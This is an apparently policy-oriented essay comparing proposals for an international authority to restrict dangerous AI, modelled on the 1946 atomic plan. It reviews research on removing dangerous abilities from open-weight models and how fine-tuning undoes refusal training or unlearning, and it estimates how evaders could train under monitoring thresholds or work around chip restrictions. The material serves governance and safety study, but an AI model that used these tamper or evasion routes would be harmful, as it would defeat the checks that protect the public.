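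The compute limits in the two training bans differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI's limit is about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed, and Aguirre's is about fifty times as much as GPT-4 needed. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the gap between the limits equals more than six years of progress. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they thought a limit that was too high could be disastrous. They acknowledge that it is below the training compute of models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24), both of which anyone can download. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones with that much compute.

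One clause in the MIRI draft closely resembles the 1946 report. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, this "shall be assumed" to be an attempt to create superintelligence. The 1946 plan likewise made the operation itself illegal, whatever the motive. The EU's presumption is weaker because a developer can try to show that its model does not pose the risk.

But the MIRI draft would also exempt safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. Someone would have to decide whether a large model is really meant for one application and whether it could do anything else. The line would then depend partly on purpose, which the compute limit had avoided.

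The limit on cluster size is meant to make the limit on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, six months to reach 10^23 and five years to reach 10^24. An evader with an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore not train a forbidden new model in any useful time, but could break the limit on further training of an existing model in six months.

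This margin would shrink as algorithms improved. After three years at the threefold rate, the unmonitored cluster could achieve in about ten weeks what takes 10^24 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms for this reason, and because progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate.

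A fixed limit also becomes too low over time, because companies spend more on training each year and ordinary products cross it. Epoch AI, a research institute, had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by June 2025. The rule then covers more harmless models, while better algorithms let dangerous ones stay below the limit. Raising the limit would exempt more of the harmless models, but it would also exempt more of the dangerous ones.

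The European Commission can change its threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would recommend changes, and the United States and China could each veto them. This is a serious weakness because the limit has to fall regularly to stay effective, and either country could weaken it by blocking a reduction.

### Measured capability

A rule based on what a model can do targets the danger more directly. It would not restrict large but harmless models, and it would not need revising each time algorithms became more efficient.

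AI companies already use such thresholds in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for hacking, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI that improves itself. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An international rule could allow only the authority to hold a model at that level.

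Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, which they can do only once it exists. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and placed the model at that level on 1 September. If models at that level had been reserved for an international authority, OpenAI would already have had a forbidden model when it learned that the model was forbidden. By contrast, a company knows what an enrichment plant will produce before building it.

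The US government has also restricted models after they were trained. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, describes in Persuasion how Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. When the company released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic had to disable them. The rule restricted who could use the models but left them in the company's possession.

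Developers could reduce the problem by pausing training to test the model. If they paused each time the total compute had grown by a quarter, they would test about ten times between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. They would then overshoot the threshold by at most a quarter in compute, though the overshoot in ability might not be as small.

A model can also become more capable after its initial training, when someone connects it to better tools or trains it a little further. The board covered plants that needed only "subtle alterations" to become dangerous. An AI authority that adopted the same standard would have to reserve many models that had passed their tests.

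An outsider could check a model's capabilities only with access to the model. Even then, the result depends on the testers' skill, whereas any competent inspector who measures uranium gets the same reading. If testers find no dangerous ability, that may only mean they didn't know how to elicit it. A company that would lose its model if they found one also has an incentive not to help them.

### AI that carries out AI research

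Some people want to reserve AI research done by AI because it could speed itself up, as better systems do better research and produce still better systems. Scher and colleagues think this might lead to greatly superhuman AI within months or a few years. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

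Like the board's seventh class, research on atomic explosives, the proposal covers an activity rather than a material. It would leave nearly all other uses of AI free, but the activity has no obvious starting point. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research work, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised that work. If a treaty had forbidden AI from leading more than 10 per cent, Anthropic would have crossed the line some time between February and August. To know when, other countries would have had to rely on the company's figures, which were based on ratings made by its own models.

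A percentage is also easy to manipulate. Suppose a company does 100 units of research, of which AI leads 26. If it adds 30 units of routine work led by people, the AI share falls to 20 per cent, although the AI systems do as much as before. The share does not measure how fast they improve AI, which is what matters for safety.

OpenAI's 2025 framework measures speed. One sign of the Critical level for self-improvement is that the company makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This measure is closer to the danger, but it can be met only after several months of faster research have already happened.

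A treaty could instead restrict a specific act, such as starting a training run above a certain size without a person's approval. Inspectors could check the records for signatures. The rule would be clear, but it might not ensure much human control, since an employee who approves 200 proposals a day is hardly directing the research. The authority could also limit how many chips a company uses to run research agents. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't tell from the outside whether the chips are running research agents or serving customers.

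The MIRI draft restricts research by people as well. Medium-sized training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so using a new one would be a breach. The coalition would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think these restrictions are practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The atomic authority could have denied researchers the fuel for experiments, but an algorithm researcher can test many ideas on a few ordinary chips.

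Automated research could also undermine the draft's other rules. Scher and colleagues focused on training and left the use of finished models mostly unrestricted. In November 2025, they warned that once a model can do a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control its use too, which would be more invasive. If Anthropic's figure is even roughly right, AI was much closer to that point by August 2026.

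### Autonomy combined with generality

Aguirre's essay sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but does one job, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot is general but mostly waits for instructions. He considers the combination of all three the real danger. The rules would tighten as a system became strong in more of these properties, and a system strong in all three would need an approved safety plan before training. In addition, exceeding the compute limit of 10^27 FLOP would be banned outright.

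Miotti's proposal in Persuasion also depends on a system's properties. He wants an international ban on superintelligence, which he describes as vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Hardly anyone would defend building such a system by accident, and the ban would not affect any present AI products. But nobody could safely test whether a system can overpower a government. Miotti would rely on monitoring chips and data centres, so in practice inspectors would enforce a different rule from the one in the treaty. He also warns that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence might become too small to monitor.

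Aguirre's three properties are easier to observe, and they leave a wide range of valuable activities permitted. Autonomy is the weak point, because a programmer can turn a model that answers questions into one that pursues a goal for hours without changing its weights. This takes only a fairly short program that feeds the model's answers back to it and lets it use a computer. If the authority judged each model as sold, it would miss the agents that customers built from it. If it judged what customers could build, it would have to treat most large general models as autonomous, and the range of permitted activities would be much narrower than it first appeared.

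### Field of use

The rules that Washington and Beijing are most likely to agree on don't cover how anyone trains a model. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

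Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because the two governments could otherwise read the same agreement as allowing different things.

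These are quite unlike nuclear safeguards, despite the headline, because they involve no inspectors and don't limit what anyone may build. They are closer to promises not to use a weapon, which the board thought inadequate. A government could obey them for years and then break them in a second by changing a setting. Other countries could not check the setting beforehand, and after an attack they might not be able to tell whether a person had ordered it.

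However, the rules would cost companies nothing and cover a danger that a limit on training would miss, since even a small model could misread a radar signal. They also extend the principle, endorsed by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Straits Times reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the new proposals. After their summit that September, the two governments agreed only to hold talks and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these steps are not arms control because they include no enforcement or verification.

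### Who would do the reserved work

Under the 1946 plan, the authority would have carried on the dangerous activities itself, whereas the MIRI draft would bar everyone, including the authority, from training above the limit. The draft mentions an internationally monitored development project only as something that might exist before the ban ends. Banning this training for everyone removes the danger that someone seizes the authority's work, but it also leaves the authority with nothing to offer in return for restraint except safety and access to existing AI.

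Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis came closer to the board's design in 2023. They proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution able to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits. Narrow AI would stay unrestricted. They deliberately left open which rules would enforce the moratorium and whether governments would accept it. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Jordan and Robert Trager revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea by name in 2024. According to Hatz, they conceded that it would greatly affect national sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argued that new technologies may require solutions on that scale.

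Most proposals for an international laboratory are more modest. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe a safety project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would spread access to advanced systems. They compare the collaborative to the Atomic Development Authority, among other bodies, though it would have no monopoly. They worry that the collaborative could not share useful systems widely without sharing dangerous ones, and that the safety project might draw researchers away from companies where they would do more good.

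An international AI laboratory does not remove the need for a line between permitted and reserved activities. If the laboratory has a monopoly, the treaty must still define what the monopoly covers, which raises all the same problems as compute limits and capability tests. Without a monopoly, the laboratory can improve safety research but does not stop others from carrying out dangerous activities.

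In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended almost the opposite of a monopoly. In its "Plan A", the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and then advance slowly together. The plan would end secret research, whereas the other proposals would end particular kinds of research or training. *AI 2040* also recommends "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each side could destroy the other's data centres. This has the same purpose as the board's strategic balance, and it has the advantage that nobody needs to build dangerous plants in countries that have none. But publishing all research would also spread better algorithms, which would make small secret projects easier unless the deal included close tracking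 of chips.

### Four systems under three of the lines

The rules differ most clearly when applied to particular AI systems. Suppose an authority is choosing between three rules. The first is MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The second reserves any model that can break into well-defended computer systems unaided or give serious help in making chemical or biological weapons. The third reserves AI research that AI systems carry out without human direction.

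The drug-design model in this example took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train, about as much as ESM3, a protein model that an American company released in 2024. The large general model is a chatbot trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It passes the hacking and weapons tests because it has neither reserved ability. The third system is an open-weight model the size of gpt-oss-120b that a small group has fine-tuned with 10^21 FLOP until it can break into well-defended systems. The fourth is a set of agents that run on an existing model and design, carry out and judge their own AI experiments, each using less than 10^22 FLOP.

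| System | Compute limit | Capability threshold | Ban on automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-design model | Reserved, unless exempt | Depends on what else it can design | Free |
| Large general model | Reserved | Free | Free |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Free | Reserved | Free |
| Automated research system | Probably free | Free | Reserved |

The drug-design model is hard to classify because the knowledge used to design medicines can also be used to design poisons. In 2022 researchers at a small American company reversed the scoring in their drug-discovery software so that it searched for toxic compounds. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have to make the molecules to have a weapon, so testers could reasonably disagree about whether generating them counts as serious help.

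The fine-tuned model is the most worrying case. Its extra training would cost about $1,400 at $2 per chip per hour, and would use a hundredth of the compute MIRI's limit on further training allows. The EU's guidelines wouldn't cover it either, since they generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The capability threshold does cover the model, but the authority could apply it only if it knew the model existed.

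The compute limit might apply to the research agents if the authority added their experiments together. The MIRI draft already counts a large search for the best training settings as a single run. Its separate restrictions on research would probably cover the agents anyway, but a treaty with only the compute limit might not.

Each of the four systems is reserved under at least one rule, and none under all three. An authority that reserved any system that fell under even one rule would therefore reserve all of them, including the chatbot and probably the drug-design model. If it reserved only systems that fell under at least two rules, it would permit everything except perhaps the drug-design model, which is not the most worrying of the four.

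A better combination would use the rules in sequence, as the EU partly does. Developers whose models exceed a compute limit would have to submit them for testing, and the authority would reserve only those that failed. The chatbot would then be permitted, and the drug-design model would be properly tested. But this sequence would still miss the fine-tuned model and the research agents, because both would fall below the compute limit. The authority would need another rule for them, and compliance would be hard to check because the work is done on a small scale.

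### The case for reserving nothing

Many critics would leave all these activities to national law, with good arguments. The board knew what it was guarding against, because two bombs had exploded over cities and physicists could calculate roughly how much material another would take. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for AI, as Scher and colleagues say of training compute. A treaty might therefore forbid useful work for decades to prevent a harm that was never going to happen, or that would happen anyway by another route.

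Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should make society more resilient rather than try to stop AI from spreading. They thought restrictions would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few institutions, whose failure would do more damage. Hospitals and power companies can improve their defences no matter who has the AI model used to attack them, and laws against hacking and poisoning already apply.

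Poorer countries might have the most to lose. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) writes that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing out on its uses. He cites a UN advisory body's finding that the G7 countries belonged to all of the prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred other countries belonged to none. The MIRI draft would begin with a council of two, so most countries would have no vote on which AI they were allowed to build.

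The draft concedes much of this. It accepts that its treaty would give up some benefits of AI, cost companies money, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian governments, but it considers the alternative worse. It responds to the argument about resilience that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be much cheaper to make than to stop, and that attackers may have better tools for a while even where defence wins in the end.

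The disagreement is partly about when to act. Chesterman describes a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge identified in 1980. A new technology is easy to control at first, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are clear, control has become difficult and expensive. The critics are right that the evidence for any particular number is poor. But waiting for better evidence makes control harder, because every year more chips are in unknown places and fewer are needed for a given ability.

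The objections are also stronger against some of the five lines than others. They are strong against a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because it would stop ordinary commercial work on the basis of a guess. A rule that only a person may order an attack on nuclear command systems would prevent almost nothing useful, so the objections to it are weak. The objections to restricting AI that improves AI without human direction fall in between. Few people outside AI companies would miss this kind of AI at first, but they would lose any medicines and inventions that the better systems might have produced.

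## Whether shared AI models or chips can be made harmless

An AI authority that shared a model's weights would face much the same problem that the board hoped to solve by denaturing reactor fuel. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own chips and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. A counterpart to denaturing would have to remove a dangerous ability while preserving the useful ones, and make the removed ability slow, expensive and conspicuous to restore.

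Refusal training, the most common safeguard, teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, five of which included published defences against tampering. They could make every model comply with harmful requests and still keep at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge.

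A company can also keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send it questions there. The company can then screen the questions, watch for misuse and close accounts. This resembles the authority's fuel leases but is stricter, because leased fuel would have left the authority's possession. These controls don't work for a model whose weights are already public.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

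A model can't repeat facts it never learned, so a developer can remove dangerous material from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology related to weapons. They used an existing model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training text and flagged every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the total. The strict version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, had a small model read them and keep the harmless ones. Running that small model took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

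O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a fairly harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, when guessing should score 25, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no loss.

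The most important test was whether the filtered models would still lack the missing knowledge after further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, over 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid the added safeguards, but it gave the filtered models none of the missing biology knowledge.

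These models were weak even without filtering. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, while a recent open-weight model, Qwen3.5, scores 83 per cent. A stronger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains.

Removing whole documents also discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about a 30th. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because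 the leading models are far larger.

The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned about medicine, but not how hard that knowledge would be to add later. Someone with medical text can teach the model what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford tested this too, and undoing their best filter took 13 times as much medical text as undoing a standard method of removing knowledge after training. This is a useful gain, but much less dramatic than 7,000.

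### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Filtering cannot change a model that has already been trained, so researchers have tried "unlearning", which means training the model further so that it loses its knowledge of a particular subject. One leading method, RMU, uses a set of dangerous text and a set of ordinary text. It adjusts the weights until the dangerous text produces a meaningless pattern inside the model, while the ordinary text produces nearly the same pattern as before. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, works similarly.

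Dangerous knowledge is difficult to remove from a model because the same weights also support ordinary knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods on three open-weight models. One method reduced Qwen3.5 to guessing on WMDP-Bio, but its score on a broad test of knowledge also fell, from 82 per cent to 28. Another method, RMU, did much better, cutting the WMDP-Bio score from 83 per cent to 44 without reducing general knowledge.

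But the removal did not last. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material taken out, and the score rose to 78 per cent, nearly its original level. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes, so a company could restore the dangerous knowledge without meaning to. Probably RMU had only hidden the knowledge, and the further training disturbed the weights that hid it.

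Some developers try to make the removal hard to undo. During training, they repeatedly simulate an attempt to restore the dangerous ability, measure how much of it returns, and adjust the weights so that less returns the next time. This takes a lot of computation, and a model can become resistant to the simulated attempts but not to others. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that such defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in outside tests the best have lasted only several hundred.

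The record of those defences is also a reason for caution about filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues designed both the filter and most of the tests. They acknowledge that a different method might extract more than theirs did. Still, they give a plausible explanation for the difference between filtering and unlearning. Unlearning disturbs knowledge that remains somewhere in the weights, whereas undoing filtering requires teaching the model the subject.

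O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping it would be harder to correct than ignorance. This worked no better than filtering alone, and sometimes raised the model's score on the real subject. They suspect that even false biology made the model more familiar with the concepts.

### Putting the knowledge in parts that can be deleted

A filter will always miss some dangerous text, and a model may learn from what gets through. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control where in the model that knowledge goes. After each batch of text, the training algorithm calculates a change to every weight. If the text is about a dangerous subject, the developer blocks the changes to most weights, so only a small reserved part of the model learns from it. After training, the developer deletes that part.

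In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of this to remove biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text it took for each model to match one that had learned the subject normally. The last column compares this amount with the biology in the original training text, about 137 million tokens.

| How the developer removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it | Share of the biology in the original text |
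|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million | 9% |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million | 62% |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million | 67% |
| Deleting the reserved part | 92 million | 67% |

By this measure, restoring biology after filtering or deletion was close to teaching it from scratch. Unlearning had left much more of the subject in the model. The deletable part also helps when labels are poor, because once it begins to specialise in a subject, it tends to absorb unlabelled text on that subject too. The method slowed training overall by about 5 or 6 per cent.

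Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave one model separate deletable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could train this model once and delete different modules for different users, instead of training five models on differently filtered data. The method worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But to test whether the deleted knowledge would return, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, roughly a 600th of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They describe this as a test against a limited adversary.

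Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Jin and colleagues added eight new experts to every layer, trained the model to move hazardous knowledge into them, and then deleted them. They then used RMU lightly to remove some of the remaining hazardous knowledge. Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 83 per cent to 32, while its general knowledge score fell from 82 per cent to 77, with most of the loss in biology and health.

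After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the score was still 43 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the model treated with RMU alone. But the comparison favours the new method, because Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so any relevant knowledge those experts absorbed could be deleted with them. An outsider who downloads the public model would fine-tune it without those experts, so this result does not show how well the published weights would resist tampering.

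Deletable parts would suit an international authority fairly well. It could publish the reduced model and host the full one on its own servers for approved laboratories to use. But it would have to guard the deleted part for as long as the public model was in use. Each module in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model had only about 49 million parameters, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. If someone stole and published a module like this, everyone with the reduced model could immediately restore the missing ability. Filtering avoids this risk because no full version of the model has to exist.

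### Knowledge from the prompt

A model that has never learned a subject can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary with the question. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so filtering and circuit breaking worked better together than either did alone. But no combination of safeguards worked when the testers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the summary.

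O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text could read it without a model's help. This is a good reply for simple facts, but it is less convincing when a capable model can explain a difficult paper to a beginner and work out what to do next. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find and doesn't follow from ordinary science.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers have filtered abusive text out of training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into abuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that tendencies, unlike precise facts, don't depend on a few documents. If they are right, an authority worried about models that deceive people or escape human control could not expect filtering to solve the problem.

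### Biology models and hacking

Evo 2 is an open-weight biology model trained on genomes rather than text. As a safeguard, its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested this safeguard by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter version on the kind of sequences the developers had excluded. Some of the missing ability returned quickly, which suggested that the filter was not a strong safeguard by itself.

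The cost of assembling data is also a weaker obstacle here than for O'Brien and colleagues' language models. The researchers expected good text about weapons biology to be scarce and expensive, but scientists routinely publish genetic sequences in databases that anyone can search. Predicting a sequence is still far from making a working virus, so Evo 2 is better evidence that filtering is weak than that anyone is close to a weapon.

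Hacking poses a more basic problem, because the dangerous skill may be much the same as the useful one. Programmers have to find a security flaw before they can repair it, and attackers have to find it before they can exploit it. A model that reads code well enough to repair a flaw might work out how to exploit it without ever having read about hacking. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap so much.

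Their results for cybersecurity do not settle the question, because they measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject, not whether it could break into computer systems. Jin and colleagues cut Qwen3.5's score on a multiple-choice cybersecurity test from 58 per cent to 28, close to guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. But none of their general tests asked the model to write a program, so the results do not show whether it could still do so. In another model, Gemma 4, removing cybersecurity knowledge also cut the score on school arithmetic problems from 71 per cent to 54, though later fine-tuning recovered most of the loss.

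A better test would measure how well a model repairs and attacks unfamiliar software, before and after an attempt to remove its hacking ability. If both abilities declined together, the authority would have to choose between sharing a model that could hack and one that programmed poorly.

### The cost of undoing the safeguard

The Manhattan Project scientists had estimated that undoing denaturing would take one to three years without ready-made separation plants. O'Brien and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. This did not defeat the filter, but they concede that anyone who can run 10,000 steps can afford to run more. They think the main obstacle would be getting good training text. The developers of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on their data and tests, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars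 and find expert help.

Undoing a filter should never cost more than training a new model without one. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, training would take about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That would cost roughly $32,000 at $2 per chip-hour, with the chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. A model the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would cost about $7 million. A government with 3,200 H100s could train the larger model in less than seven weeks, if it already had the text and the engineers. Even larger models would cost more, but for anyone who has the chips, these upper limits are still much shorter than the board's delay.

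Filtering therefore depends on controlling chips, much as denaturing uranium depends on controlling enrichment plants. It also depends on other developers filtering their models. If a rival publishes an equally capable model without a filter, an attacker will use that one.

The biggest disadvantage of AI models compared with denatured uranium is that they can be copied. A government separating denatured uranium would have to repeat the work for every kilogram, whereas someone who restores a dangerous ability to a model has to succeed only once and can then give the result to everybody. Restoring the ability is also very hard to detect, because two chips running for a few days look like any other small computing job. The safeguard could still stop a person with little money or skill, at least until a more capable group published a restored version.

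### Chips that run models but do not train them

An authority could try to denature the chips instead. Answering one customer's question takes only a modest number of chips, but a large training run takes thousands that constantly exchange data. If chips could communicate quickly only within small groups, they might still be useful for running models but very inconvenient for training large ones. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a version of this in 2024, with each chip exchanging data at full speed only with a fixed set of others.

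If each group contained 64 H100s, a group would need about 15 months for a training run of 10^24 FLOP and more than 12 years for one of 10^25, but it could do 10^21 FLOP of fine-tuning in 11 hours. The restriction would therefore delay large new models but would hardly affect someone restoring a dangerous ability to an existing one.

A milder restriction has already failed. After the United States limited exports of fast, well-connected chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with chip-to-chip links less than half as fast as the H100's. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months by organising the work to suit the slower links. In October 2023 the United States dropped its limit on link speed and limited computing performance instead. Restricting chips to fixed groups of 64 would be much stricter, but developers would again have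 a strong reason to find ways around it. One way already exists, which is to use methods for training over slow connections, such as those used for INTELLECT-1.

The line between running and training a model has also become less clear. Developers now improve many models by having them attempt problems and learn from the results, and much of the computing goes into generating the attempts. Restricted chips would do that work well. The restrictions would also make some lawful uses less efficient. DeepSeek has described serving V3 to its customers from groups of at least 320 chips, because a large mixture-of-experts model runs more efficiently when its experts are spread over many chips.

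Restricted chips have one advantage over filtered models. Nobody can copy a modified chip, so an evader would have to alter thousands of them one by one. This might be quick if the limit were only a software setting, but if the chips were built without the fast connections, the evader would have to rebuild the hardware, which is much closer to the labour of separating uranium. Restricting new chips would still leave unrestricted ones in use until their owners replaced them.

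### The four-month lag

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones, so an authority would have little time to decide whether an ability was too dangerous to share. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

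The lag varies by ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Interconnects cautions that such measurements are incomplete because they test models in simple, standard set-ups, without the programming tools the models are trained to use. The real gap could be larger or smaller.

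If open-weight models stay as far behind closed models in cybersecurity as they are now, one could match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for hacking in September 2026, by March or April 2027. This projection is rough because Epoch's index does not measure OpenAI's threshold. A large model takes months to prepare and train, so the developer of that open-weight model may already have chosen its training text. A developer has to decide before training begins whether to filter out a dangerous subject or confine it to a part of the model that can be deleted, often before it is clear from any closed model that the subject is dangerous. A developer can use unlearning after the danger is known, but ordinary fine-tuning can undo it.

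## Warning signs and technical knowledge for an AI authority

If nobody can reliably make shared models or chips harmless, an AI authority would have to notice breaches early enough for governments to respond. The 1946 board expected this to be fairly easy with atomic energy, because any national uranium mine would have been illegal whatever its purpose. AI has no equally clear warning sign, although an undeclared data centre comes fairly close.

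### Four possible danger signals

| Act | What outsiders can see | What they can learn only with access | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a large data centre without declaring it | The building, its cooling and its power supply | Which chips it holds and what they do | Ordinary cloud computing, or a late declaration |
| Buying chips without reporting them | Makers' sales records and customs data | Where resold chips are now | Resale, breakdowns, poor bookkeeping |
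| Training a model above a compute limit | Almost nothing | The chips' logs and the developer's records | A large but lawful job |
| Holding a model above a capability threshold | Nothing, until someone releases or misuses it | What the model can do | Disagreement over what the tests mean |

Governments could agree to declare every data centre above a certain size. An undeclared one would then be a breach in itself, and most large ones would show up in satellite images. But honest countries would have hundreds of large data centres under an AI treaty, whereas they would have had no uranium mines of their own under the 1946 plan. Some owners would declare their data centres late, so a missing declaration would often be a mistake.

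Nearly all the warning from a data centre comes while it is being built. The AI company xAI says that in 2024 it installed 100,000 H100 chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, that many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, in about seven hours. An evader could reach the same total with 320 chips in 90 days. Those chips would draw less than half a megawatt, so their power use would not stand out from that of other businesses.

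Chip records are a useful check on satellite images but a poor warning sign on their own. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and the authority lost track of one in a hundred, the 100,000 missing chips could fill another data center the size of the one in Memphis, but most of them would probably be broken or resold.

A training run is much harder to see. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 without releasing them, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The public learned of them in November from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that Anthropic had allowed to study its internal data. Anthropic broke no rule, but someone watching its data centres from outside could not have told that it was training these models.

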